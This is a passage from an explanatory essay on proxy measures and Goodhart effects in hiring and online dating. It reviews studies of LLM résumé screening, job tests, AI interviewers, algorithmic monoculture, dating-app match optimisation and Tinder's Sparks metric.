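These results don't contradict the much larger effects in the earlier study, since Pagan and colleagues compared language models only with each other. But Xu and colleagues gave their screeners only the summaries, and a screener given the whole résumé would probably show less bias. Presentation can still matter then. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes that made screening results least stable, even though the candidate's competence stayed the same.

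### When everyone writes for the same screener

When a screener rewards a certain style, every applicant who learns this has a reason to adopt it. Suppose the screener measures quality perfectly, except that it adds half a standard deviation to the score of anyone who uses a particular writing tool. Suppose also that quality is normally distributed and the employer interviews the top-scoring 10%.

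| Other applicants using the tool | Chance of an interview with the tool | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 10% |
| Half | 14% | 6% |
| All | 10% | 4% |

Using the tool always improves an applicant's chance. But once everyone uses it, each applicant's chance returns to 10%, the same as without the tool, and anyone who stops using it lowers their own chance.

The employer loses little when only some applicants use the tool. Her interviewees average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean if nobody or everybody uses it, and 1.70 if half do. She would lose more if the bonus were larger, or if weaker applicants were more likely to use the tool. Partial use mostly harms applicants who don't have the tool or don't want it.

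The favoured style may also change. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the dominant model's style spreads through successive pools of applicants and becomes harder to compete against. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young jobseekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. Applicants often don't know whether a program or a person will read their application first, and a person may dislike a style that the program favours.

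The number of applications creates a similar feedback loop. Galdin and Silbert found that jobs on Freelancer.com received an average of 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application was 45% as likely to succeed as before. A freelancer who wanted as much work as before had to apply for more than twice as many jobs, and each extra application lowered everyone else's odds.

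### More applications, and how employers respond

Application numbers have grown in the wider labour market too. In September 2026 LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said that jobseekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). He described "a sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar". The business-software firm Workday found a median of 69 applicants per filled job in October, up from 58 a year earlier, according to *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a post by Past the Bots, a company that offers résumé checks.

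AI is probably only part of the reason applications have increased. Burleigh also reports that US job openings fell to a five-month low in August 2026 and that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. People apply for more jobs when jobs are scarce, whether or not they use AI. Cui and colleagues found no large jump in applications in the months after Freelancer.com launched its tool, perhaps because the platform limits how many each member can send.

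Employers can't read every application. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers on Freelancer.com considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT, compared with 12 before, but the number of applications grew faster, so the share they considered fell by about 14 percentage points. Other employers have turned to software. In a 2025 survey by the consulting company Insight Global, which Burleigh cites, 99% of hiring managers said they used AI somewhere in hiring, and some firms now use it to conduct interviews. LinkedIn's assistant narrows the pool of applicants but, according to Shapero, doesn't reject anyone automatically.

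It is unclear whether this has made hiring faster. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that hiring is taking longer, while Workday figures cited by Past the Bots show the time to fill a job staying at around 60 days.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers invest in screening that generative AI can't game, or hire people for short trials and judge them by their work. A supervised work sample would fit the first suggestion. Our employer could ask applicants to reconcile a set of accounts in her office, where she can see who does the work. If applicants did the exercise at home, a language model could do much of it, as with a cover letter. Sackett and colleagues' validity estimate for work samples comes from studies that mostly predate these tools, so it may be too high for unsupervised exercises.

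Fore (2026), in *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'*, describes hiring managers sifting through fake applications as well as AI-generated ones. Identity checks can remove invented applicants, but they don't reveal whether a real applicant wrote her own letter.

Supervised tests and in-person meetings also take staff time for every candidate. An employer with 69 applicants might have time to see eight, and would still have to choose those eight from their written applications.

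## Where scoring candidates improves hiring

An employer who has to pick eight people from 69 applications can use a score or her own impression. Both are imperfect, so the useful comparison is between the score and how she would otherwise have chosen, as with Neth's actual proxy loss. Several studies have made that comparison inside firms, and scoring has often done better.

### A job test at 15 firms

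In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company gave applicants an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour in various work situations. It then rated each applicant green, yellow or red, using the answers it had found best predicted success in the job. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whoever they preferred.

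The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for lasting differences between locations and for changes that affected every location at once. They had records of nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them from after testing began. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Among people who had already left, the increase was about 14%, close to the 12% David Autor and David Scarborough had found in an earlier study of retail jobs.

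The test's benefit seemed to grow in the quarters after each introduction, perhaps because managers were learning how to use the ratings. If applicants had learned to game the test, the benefit should have shrunk over time.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at managers who overruled the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. On average, managers did this at 22% of the maximum possible rate. Those who did it more made worse hires, who stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in the manager's rate. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most should have made the best hires.

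The records don't include job offers, so some managers may have hired yellow applicants only because the green ones had turned them down. But the result held where there were at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers also compared hired red applicants with people the manager had passed over that month but hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4% longer than those yellows, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

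These firms would probably have done better by relying more on the test. But the test put little optimisation pressure on applicants, because it rated 48% of them green and managers hired about 19%. A manager who never overruled it would typically have had two or three green applicants for every job and would have chosen among them by other means. The study doesn't show what would happen if a firm always hired the top scorer out of thousands.

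### Whether a long stay means a good hire

The main result concerns job tenure, which Hoffman calls "one proxy" of a worker's quality in Analysis Group's interview with him, *The Hiring Revolution*. It is a reasonable proxy for these firms because half of their staff left within 99 days, after spending the first weeks in paid training. Suppose training takes three weeks. Someone who stays 99 days then does 78 days of useful work, while someone who stays 25% longer does about 103, or 32% more, so the firm gains even if both work at the same speed.

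But people may also stay in a job because they have nowhere better to go, which suits the employer but doesn't make the job a good match for them. The testing company also advertised its test as a way to reduce turnover, so tenure was close to what the test was designed to improve.

Hoffman and colleagues therefore checked output per hour, which they had for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. They estimated that testing raised it by about 7% of a standard deviation, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Workers rated green, yellow and red produced about the same amount per hour. Managers who often overruled the test did not hire noticeably faster workers, so they don't seem to have been trading longer tenure for speed. The test apparently helped firms find people who would stay, with no clear effect on speed. Output per hour also omits some things that matter, such as whether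 a caller's problem was solved.

### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different change, in which software conducted the interview but people still made the decision. They worked with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. All interviewers followed the same guide, and applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

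Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

Much of the increase in starts came from the additional offers that the AI interviews led to. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and also 6% more likely to still be there after a month. Once people had started, they were therefore about equally likely to last the month in both groups, so the additional hires don't appear to have been worse at staying.

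The company judged its hiring by whether people started and stayed a month, which is a poor measure of how well they served customers. In a later revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that the productivity records cover only some of these workers, and that the experiment involved one company and one kind of job. Recruiters also knew which applicants the AI had interviewed, so they could have judged those applicants more leniently. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

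The AI interviewed applicants but didn't score or rank them, so this is evidence that an employer can improve the information behind a decision, not that she should select more strictly on it. The AI covered enough of the required topics for the interview to count as comprehensive in 42% of its interviews, compared with 39% of those done by humans. Recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test when the AI had done the interview. Technical problems occurred in 7% of AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

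Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores than those who chose a person, so the choice is a signal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, firms lose if they offer a choice and ignore the signal. If they use the signal without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment.

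### A résumé screener that overrode recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large technology employer, where a program read the résumés of about 40,000 applicants for software engineering jobs. The program had learned from several hundred thousand earlier applications which ones led to a job offer. It estimated that about 800 of the new applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the other half went through the company's usual screeners, who didn't know about the program.

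The screeners interviewed about half of the applicants sent to them. Comparing the two halves therefore shows how candidates performed when the program favoured them but the screeners would have rejected them. The interviewers didn't know how anyone had been selected. About 37% of these candidates passed their interviews, making them 14% more likely to pass than candidates favoured by both the program and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer.

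The program was built to predict offers, so success in interviews shows only that it did this well. Job performance is a better check because the program was not trained on it. Once hired, the candidates whom only the program had favoured were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted per day. Programmers could easily game this measure if their pay depended on it, but the company did not reward it, and colleagues reviewed each contribution. Cowgill's paper is a draft, so the exact figures are provisional.

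Combining human and machine judgement added little. Screeners who learned that the program had chosen someone agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged independently. Their ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but added no predictive value after accounting for the program's score.

### Copying past choices

Hiring programs can also reproduce the mistakes of the people they learn from. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The program had learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected these faults but could not be sure that the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The bias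 came from past recruitment rather than from optimising the score, so this was a poor measure from the start and not a Goodhart effect.

Cowgill's program also learned from past decisions by a company's biased recruiters, yet it led to better hires. He explains this with a model in which the outcome depends on what counts as a success in the records and how consistent the recruiters were.

Suppose a company repeatedly chooses between two applicants for one interview, only one of whom went to a famous university. If interviewed, 30% of the famous-university graduates and 60% of the others would get an offer, but the screeners usually prefer the famous university. One program learns to predict whom the screeners invite, and another learns to predict who gets an offer. In the second program's records, everyone without an offer counts as a failure, including people the company never interviewed.

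| Share of interviews that screeners give to the less famous graduate | Offers per interview, screeners | Offers per interview, program trained on invitations | Offers per interview, program trained on offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% | 30% |

The program trained on invitations always chooses the famous-university graduate, because the screeners usually did. In the first row, the program trained on offers corrects this mistake. It ranks graduates of less famous universities first because they succeeded in 24% of all cases (40% of 60%), compared with 18% for the others (60% of 30%). In the second row, they succeeded in only 12% of cases, compared with 24% for the others, because the screeners rarely invited them. The program then always chooses the worse group, and so does worse than the screeners, who occasionally chose the better one.

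In this example, the program corrects the bias only if the screeners choose the better group more than a third of the time. Inconsistent screeners therefore help a program that learns from results, because their unusual choices show what happens to people they would normally reject. Cowgill found that the gains in his experiment came mainly from applicants whom human screeners had evaluated inconsistently. Many of these applicants had no referral or had gone to less prestigious colleges.

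The testing company in Hoffman and colleagues' study trained its test on later performance, which is closer to what employers want than invitations or offers. But training on performance requires a good measure of it, which firms can collect only for the people they hire.

### Results exist only for the people hired

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is a recorded outcome that a program learns from, such as whether a new bookkeeper did well. The people an employer hired may differ from those she rejected in ways the program's data doesn't record.

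Suppose 100 applicants for bookkeeping jobs have no certificate, and 20 would do well. An employer hires ten of them because of their excellent references, and nine do well. Another 100 applicants have a certificate, and 60 would do well. She hires 50 of these, and 35 do well. A program trained on the certificates and results of the people she hired, but not their references, will predict that 90% of applicants without certificates would do well, and only 70% of those with them. If she then lets the program choose without reading references, it will favour applicants without certificates, of whom only 20% would do well.

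Testing the program on other past hires would not reveal the mistake, because the employer chose those people by their references too. She needs to know how some of the people she would normally reject perform. Cowgill got this information by giving interviews at random, though only among applicants the program had rated highly. Hoffman and colleagues got some of it without an experiment, from applicants who were passed over at first and hired later. But people who are still available months later could differ from those who took other jobs, although the researchers found no link between the delay and workers' quality. A firm can also use a screening system that explores by sometimes selecting people in order to learn about them.

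Another approach would be to find out what happened to rejected applicants elsewhere. But employment records mostly show whether another employer hired them, not how well they did the job.

### When many employers use one screener

A screening program may improve hiring at one firm and still cause harm when many firms use it. Suppose a good bookkeeper applies to ten firms, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the firms make independent mistakes, her chance of ten rejections is about one in ten million. If they all use the same screener and it gives her the same score each time, the chance is 20%. Good applicants average two wrongful rejections per ten applications in both cases, but with a shared screener the same applicants get all of them.

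Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this situation, called *algorithmic monoculture*, in 2021. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) quotes their description of applicants "locked out of the market" by a shared algorithm, and notes that they call this a common concern without explicitly endorsing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own result concerns harm to employers. If two firms hire from the same ranking, the second firm gets the next person on the list and is affected by any mistakes in it, whereas ranking the applicants itself would have provided a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms together can make worse hires than if both had used separate, less accurate methods. This can happen even when each firm, acting alone, does better by using the shared ranking.

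*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first large field study of such rejections, covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The models recommended against 42% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection.

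Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, only about 3% would be rejected for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 on the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance.

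Bommasani and colleagues then examined an earlier audit in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The audit is a weak comparison because it used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, so even employers who judged them separately and well would tend to reject the same people. The study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, so we can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. There is some reason to worry, since pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could be marked down in every application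 during that time.

Few applicants would be shut out if they applied widely enough. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

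Wider use could also reduce the benefit to employers. In Cowgill's experiment, the candidates the program favoured were 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers, perhaps because other employers had overlooked them. If those employers used the same program, they would compete for the same people.

### How firms judge the quality of a hire

Firms usually judge a hire by how long the person stays, how the manager rates them and, where possible, how much they produce. All three also depend on what happens after the person is hired. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial services company that introduced an AI tool to guide call-centre staff training. The training reduced call-handling time by 10%, with larger effects for newer staff. A firm that introduced such training at the same time as a new hiring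 test could easily credit the test with the improvement.

The same confusion can arise between branches. Suppose 80% of new bookkeepers stay for a year at a firm's best-run branch, compared with 60% elsewhere, and the manager accounts for the whole difference. If the firm tries a new test at the best branch first and compares that branch with the others, the test will seem to raise retention by 20 percentage points even if it is useless. Hoffman and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each location with its own past. They also allowed for local unemployment, since people are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce.

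Some managers also give more generous ratings than others, and a manager who chose a bookkeeper has a reason to defend the choice. If the firm trains its screening program on these ratings, the program will partly learn whom managers like, which brings back the problem of copying past choices. If the firm pays recruiters according to the ratings, recruiters have a reason to press managers for good ones, and the ratings may rise as they did for freelancers. A firm can meet a retention target by keeping people who do poor work.

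Our employer could get a fairer comparison by asking an accountant who hasn't seen the test scores to check a sample of each new bookkeeper's work after six months. The employer should compare bookkeepers who had the same manager and training. With only a few hires a year, though, it could take her a long time to learn whether the test had helped.

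## Matches, conversations and lasting relationships in online dating

A dating platform usually can't see what happens between two people after they exchange phone numbers, so it has to judge its recommendations mostly by activity inside the app. An employer, by contrast, can check a new bookkeeper's work after six months.

### What a platform can see

A man on a dating app views a woman's profile and decides whether to like it. If they like each other's profiles, they match and can write to each other. Some matches lead to conversations, some conversations to a date, and a few dates to a relationship.

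| Step | Can the platform observe it? |
|---|---|
| Profile view, like and match | Yes |
| Conversation | Yes, until the pair move to another messaging service |
| Date | Only if they mention it in the app or answer a question about it |
| Relationship | Only if one of them reports it |

A deleted account tells the platform little, because people leave when they have met someone and also when they have given up.

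A dating app can increase a man's matches while reducing his dates by showing him more of the users who like almost everyone. Suppose it shows him 100 profiles a month. Half belong to selective users, who match with him 4% of the time, and 25% of those matches lead to a date. The other half belong to users who like almost everyone. They match with him 10% of the time, but only 5% of those matches lead to a date.

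| Profiles shown in a month | Matches | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 selective users, 50 who like almost everyone | 7 | 0.75 |
| 100 who like almost everyone | 10 | 0.50 |

An app that maximised matches would show him only the second kind of user. His matches would rise by 43%, but his dates would fall by a third. If more than 10% of his matches with these users led to dates, however, the same change would bring him more dates. The platform can't tell from its match counts whether his dates are rising or falling.

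### An algorithm that maximises matches

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, worked with a large American dating app whose main objective was to produce as many matches as possible. The app had about 800,000 active users and showed each only three to nine profiles a day. Two people didn't have to see each other on the same day to match. If a woman liked a man before he had seen her, her profile joined a backlog of people who had liked him, and they matched if he later liked her back.

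The app's existing algorithm favoured profiles the user would probably like. The new one also factored in whether the other person would like the user back, and how likely each was to log in. Suppose a man has a 60% chance of liking Anna and she has a 5% chance of liking him, while for Beth the chances are 40% and 30%. Showing him Anna is more likely to produce a like, but if each sees the other's profile, he has a 12% chance of matching with Beth and only a 3% chance with Anna.

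Rios and colleagues also found that recent matches make users choosier. A user's mood or a good date outside the app can affect both matches and likes, so the researchers used a change in the app's rules to isolate the effect of matches. In May 2019 the app began showing users people who had already liked them but had not logged in for more than 45 days, which gave some users extra matches. The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw such profiles with 8,398 similar users whose inactive admirers the app could not show, for instance because they had moved away. Each extra match reduced the chance that a user would like a profile on the next visit by 3.2% to 6.3%, depending on the statistical model.

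Rios and colleagues suggest that users with new matches may have less time for further conversations, or may feel more hopeful about getting a date soon. The extra matches in the study were with people who had not opened the app for weeks, many of whom may never have replied. Users couldn't tell this within the study's three days, so they became choosier about everyone else because of matches that were probably worth little.

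Because this choosiness reduces later likes, the new algorithm subtracts a penalty for matches that will cause it. In simulations, when a user had several recent matches, the algorithm kept him liking profiles at a steady rate by holding back some of his admirers for later and showing him more attractive profiles. Both methods make sense if the goal is matches, but a man with three promising conversations may have a good reason to stop liking new profiles, and more attractive alternatives could lead him to neglect the people he is already talking to.

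For a week in August 2020, the app used the new algorithm in Houston and kept the old one in two other Texas markets. The table compares that week with the week before.

| Market | Likes, before | Likes, during | Matches, before | Matches, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

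After allowing for the changes in the other two markets, the researchers estimated that the algorithm increased matches by at least 27%, even though the app's business rules let it choose only 38% of the profiles. Houston's improvement was more than twice that of any other sizeable market on the app, and a second test in Austin supported the result, which makes it less likely that Houston simply had a good week. Of the 186 additional matches in Houston, 169 came from an increase in matches based on likes that users had given that week, so the algorithm was not merely using up old likes.

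Matches per 100 likes also rose in Houston, from 6.4 to 8.8, so users needed fewer likes for each match. But the test did not measure whether anyone replied, met or stayed together. The additional matches could have been better than usual, because the algorithm looked for mutual interest, or worse, because an algorithm that rewards a high chance of being liked back tends to favour people who like almost everyone. The 27% increase is therefore good evidence that a platform can raise this proxy, but it can't show whether there was a Goodhart effect.

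### More choice and choosier users

Apps can also make people more selective by making it easier to look at one more profile. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) model this effect in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online*, where people view profiles one at a time. When viewing takes less effort, people gain more from using the platform, but any two of them are less likely to match because each is more willing to wait for somebody better.

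A simpler version shows why a falling match rate can be good news. Suppose that the value of a possible partner is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that people's tastes are unrelated, and that everyone likes only profiles worth at least *r* to them. If viewing a profile costs *c*, the best threshold satisfies:

(1 − *r*)³ / 2 = *c*

The left side is the expected gain from viewing one more profile. The man likes the woman with probability 1 − *r*, she likes him with the same probability, and an acceptable partner exceeds his threshold by (1 − *r*)/2 on average.

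| Cost of viewing a profile | Profiles liked | Profiles viewed per match | Average value of a match | Value after viewing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 20% | 25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.0005 | 10% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In one example, making profiles easier to view cuts the share of views that end in a match by three quarters, yet everyone is better off. A platform that judged itself by this share would conclude that it had got worse. The example assumes that people can judge a partner's value from a profile. If they can't, they may use the extra views to pursue apparent differences between people that they no longer see on a first date.

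A growing dating platform usually gives users more potential partners, which lets them be choosier, but also more rivals, which should make them less choosy. Ershov and colleagues also allow for choice overload, where people have to sort through more unsuitable profiles. In their model, market growth first raises and then lowers the value of searching, while the chance of a match between any two users falls throughout. They cite a 2024 study by Fong, which found that people were less likely to use a dating platform when told that its market was larger. This suggests that a large pool can discourage users as well as make them more selective, which is one argument for limiting choice.

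### Predicting who will suit whom

A platform could avoid relying on matches if it could predict compatibility before two people met. In 2017 the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested whether questionnaires can predict it. Single people answered more than 100 questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates and reported how attracted they were to each person. The researchers used machine learning to predict attraction from the answers.

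The researchers divided attraction into three parts: how attracted a person generally is to others, how attractive others generally find that person, and the attraction particular to a pair. Suppose Clara rates her dates 5 on average, which is also the average for the whole event, and David receives an average of 6. Based on these averages, she would be expected to rate him 6. If she rates him 8, the extra two points reflect something particular to the two of them. The questionnaires predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in the first part and 7% to 27% in the second, but none in the third.

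To bring compatible people together, a platform most needs to predict this last part. General popularity is easier to predict, but an app that recommends popular people to everyone gives them more admirers than they can respond to. The study measured attraction after four minutes, so a questionnaire might still predict some compatibility that takes longer to emerge.

In 2020, Joel, Eastwick, Finkel and many other researchers analysed data from 43 earlier studies of more than 11,000 couples in established relationships. People's own reports about the relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed and how much they appreciated each other, predicted up to 45% of the variation in its quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Individual characteristics such as life satisfaction and depression predicted up to 21% at the start and 12% at the end, but added nothing once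 the researchers knew how people felt about the relationship. None of the measures predicted well whether a relationship would get better or worse.

The best predictors therefore don't exist until two people have become a couple. Longer profiles may still help users rule out people who want different things, such as children. But the results give reason to doubt stronger claims, such as eHarmony's. According to Ershov and colleagues, this early dating site used 258 questions and advertised its algorithm as "proven to predict the success of long-term relationships". Neither study tested eHarmony's algorithm.

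### Tinder's Sparks

If a platform can't predict relationships from profiles, it can try to measure a later step than the match, as Tinder recently did. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder's CEO is betting that better conversations can rescue a stagnant business*, describes how Spencer Rascoff took over Tinder in July 2025, a few months after becoming chief executive of its owner, Match Group. He asked employees what success looked like. Some gave him blank stares, and those who answered often mentioned the quarterly profit targets the company had promised investors. Even designers and engineers were judging their work by these targets.

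This was a difference in goals, not a Goodhart effect, and profit targets gave designers little idea of how to help users meet people.

Rascoff introduced a measure called *Sparks*, based on conversations between matched users that reach at least six back-and-forth exchanges. Tinder had analysed millions of messages and found that conversations of this length were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet. Match Group (2026) called Sparks "a proxy for real connection" in its first-quarter 2026 results.

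Umoh describes Sparks as tracking conversations, while Match Group defined them in its February 2026 results as the number of users engaging in "six-way conversations". Under Match Group's definition, someone with ten such conversations would count once. A second measure, *Sparks Coverage*, shows how broadly Sparks occur among Tinder's users.

The company gave no formula for Coverage in its results, but its figures for March 2026 fit a ratio of Sparks to monthly users. Sparks fell by 1% from a year earlier and monthly users fell by 7%, which would raise that ratio by about 6%. The company reported a 6% rise in Coverage.

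| Period | Sparks | Sparks Coverage | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Not reported | Up 4% on a year earlier | Not reported worldwide |
| March 2026 | Down 1% on a year earlier | Up 6% on a year earlier | Monthly users down 7% |
| April to June 2026 | Broadly stable compared with the previous quarter | Broadly stable compared with the previous quarter | Daily users down 4% on a year earlier |
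| July 2026 | "Substantially higher" than a year earlier | "Substantially higher" than a year earlier | Trends better than in the previous quarter |

If Coverage is this ratio, it can rise because people leave. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users have a Spark, so Coverage is 40%. Over the next year, 70 users who never had a conversation leave, and four others stop having Sparks. Coverage rises to 396 out of 930, or 42.6%, although fewer people are having long conversations. Coverage is still useful to someone deciding whether to join, because it is a better guide to an individual's chances than the total is. Sparks are a better guide to how many people the app is helping. The total may have started to recover earlier among younger users, since StockStory (2025) reported that Sparks had increased among Generation Z in the third quarter of 2025 while the total number of active users fell.

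According to Umoh, Tinder's matches had risen by 14% in a year by October 2026, but in the second quarter its revenue fell by 1% and its paying users by 5%. Match Group's third-quarter results, published on 2 November, showed a single-digit percentage fall in revenue, according to IT-Times' *Match Group unter Druck* (2026), and StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reported another fall in paying users. These figures can't show whether Sparks is a good proxy for relationships, because a dating app could lose paying users either by helping more couples get together or by getting worse.

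### What else could raise Sparks

Tinder found a correlation in conversations from before anyone was trying to lengthen them. People who like each other probably write more, but getting two indifferent people to exchange six messages won't make them like each other. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, which also applied to the firm that filled posts faster by dropping the second interview.

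Suppose 1,000 conversations a month reach six exchanges, and 300 of these lead to a plan to meet. Tinder then adds suggested replies, which help another 500 conversations reach six exchanges, but only 25 of these lead to a plan. The number of long conversations rises by 50%, while plans to meet rise by 8%. The proxy has become less informative, but users are still slightly better off. If answering the additional messages also took time away from better conversations, and users made 50 fewer plans as a result, the total would fall to 275, 8% below the original 300. Such a loss is possible because users' attention seems to be limited. Rios and colleagues found that recent matches make people less interested in new profiles.

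Messages written by AI could make Sparks a weaker measure, just as language models made tailored job proposals a weaker signal. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that Hinge, another Match Group app, now has an AI feature that suggests conversation starters. This may lead to real dates if it helps a shy person get past the first message. If the AI keeps writing after that, it is more likely to make Sparks unreliable, because the length of the conversation would then be weak evidence of either person's interest.

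The app could also raise Sparks without writing anything. For example, it could recommend people who enjoy chatting but rarely meet anyone, or make it harder to share a phone number. Two people who arrange to meet after four exchanges and continue by phone may never produce a Spark, even though the app has served its purpose. Swindlers can keep up long conversations too. Match Group says Tinder's facial verification has cut interactions with "bad actors" by more than half where the company has introduced it. This could lower Sparks while making the app better.

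Match Group attributed the increase in July 2026 to updated recommendation algorithms. The company could test for a Goodhart effect by checking whether six-exchange conversations led to plans to meet as often after the update as before. If they did, the rise in Sparks would be good news. If they led to plans less often, the total number of plans would show whether users had gained anything. The company has not published how often these conversations lead to plans or the total number of plans.

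Match Group's 2026 results still list adjusted operating profit among the main measures that determine managers' pay. Designers may now aim to increase Sparks, but their managers have a reason to prefer ways of doing so that also raise profit.

### Asking people whether they met

Hinge measures a later step by asking users. In 2018 it introduced We Met, a feature that privately asks people who have exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would like to see that type of person again. Hinge can use the answers to improve its recommendations.

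This measure is closer to the goal than a count of messages. It counts two people who meet after four exchanges as a success, but not two who write for a month without meeting. AI-written messages can't directly produce a date, though they could lead to disappointing dates, which answers to the second part of the question might show.

Many people won't answer when Hinge asks how a date went. Suppose 40 of 100 dates go well, and people answer after 60% of the good dates but only 20% of the bad ones. Hinge receives 24 good reports and 12 bad ones, so two thirds of the reports are good even though only 40% of the dates were. Hinge can still use the reports to compare two recommendation methods if the response rates for good and bad dates are the same under both. But if it sends reminders only to people who seem to be getting on well, the share of good reports will rise even if the dates are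 no better. People who have deleted the app may not answer at all, including some who left because they found a partner.

A good first date is also only a proxy for a relationship. Using Sparks and follow-up questions together would be sensible. Sparks cover everyone and are available immediately, and follow-up answers from a random sample of users could show whether Sparks still predict dates.

### Marriages and divorces

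Public marriage and divorce records are a measure of relationships that no dating platform controls. Ershov and colleagues compared the average number of sessions per person on dating platforms in American counties with the number of marriages and divorces there the following year. For dating websites, they used household browsing records from 2002 to 2013. For mobile apps, they used two panels of phone users covering 2017 to 2023, excluding 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

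Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because a county with many single people may have both more online dating and a different number of weddings. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that changes local use of dating platforms but should not affect local marriages in any other way. Their main instrument was the use of dating platforms in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Apps commonly let people see profiles up to 160 kilometres away, so when more people join in nearby counties, the app becomes more useful to local residents and more of them should use it.

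| Effect of 1% more use on the following year's numbers | Websites, 2002–2013 | Apps, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages | No detectable effect | Down 0.40% |
| Divorces | Up 0.50% | Down 0.33% |

In the average county, a 1% change in divorces meant 1.6 divorces a year in the website period and about one in the app period.

The effects varied by age and type of app. Website use by people under 35 increased marriages by 0.23% for each 1% of use, while the increase in divorces came mainly from older users. In the app period, apps intended for relationships reduced marriages by 0.18%, about as much as casual apps (0.16%). Apps aimed at LGBTQ+ users slightly increased marriages, perhaps because these users had found it especially hard to meet partners offline.

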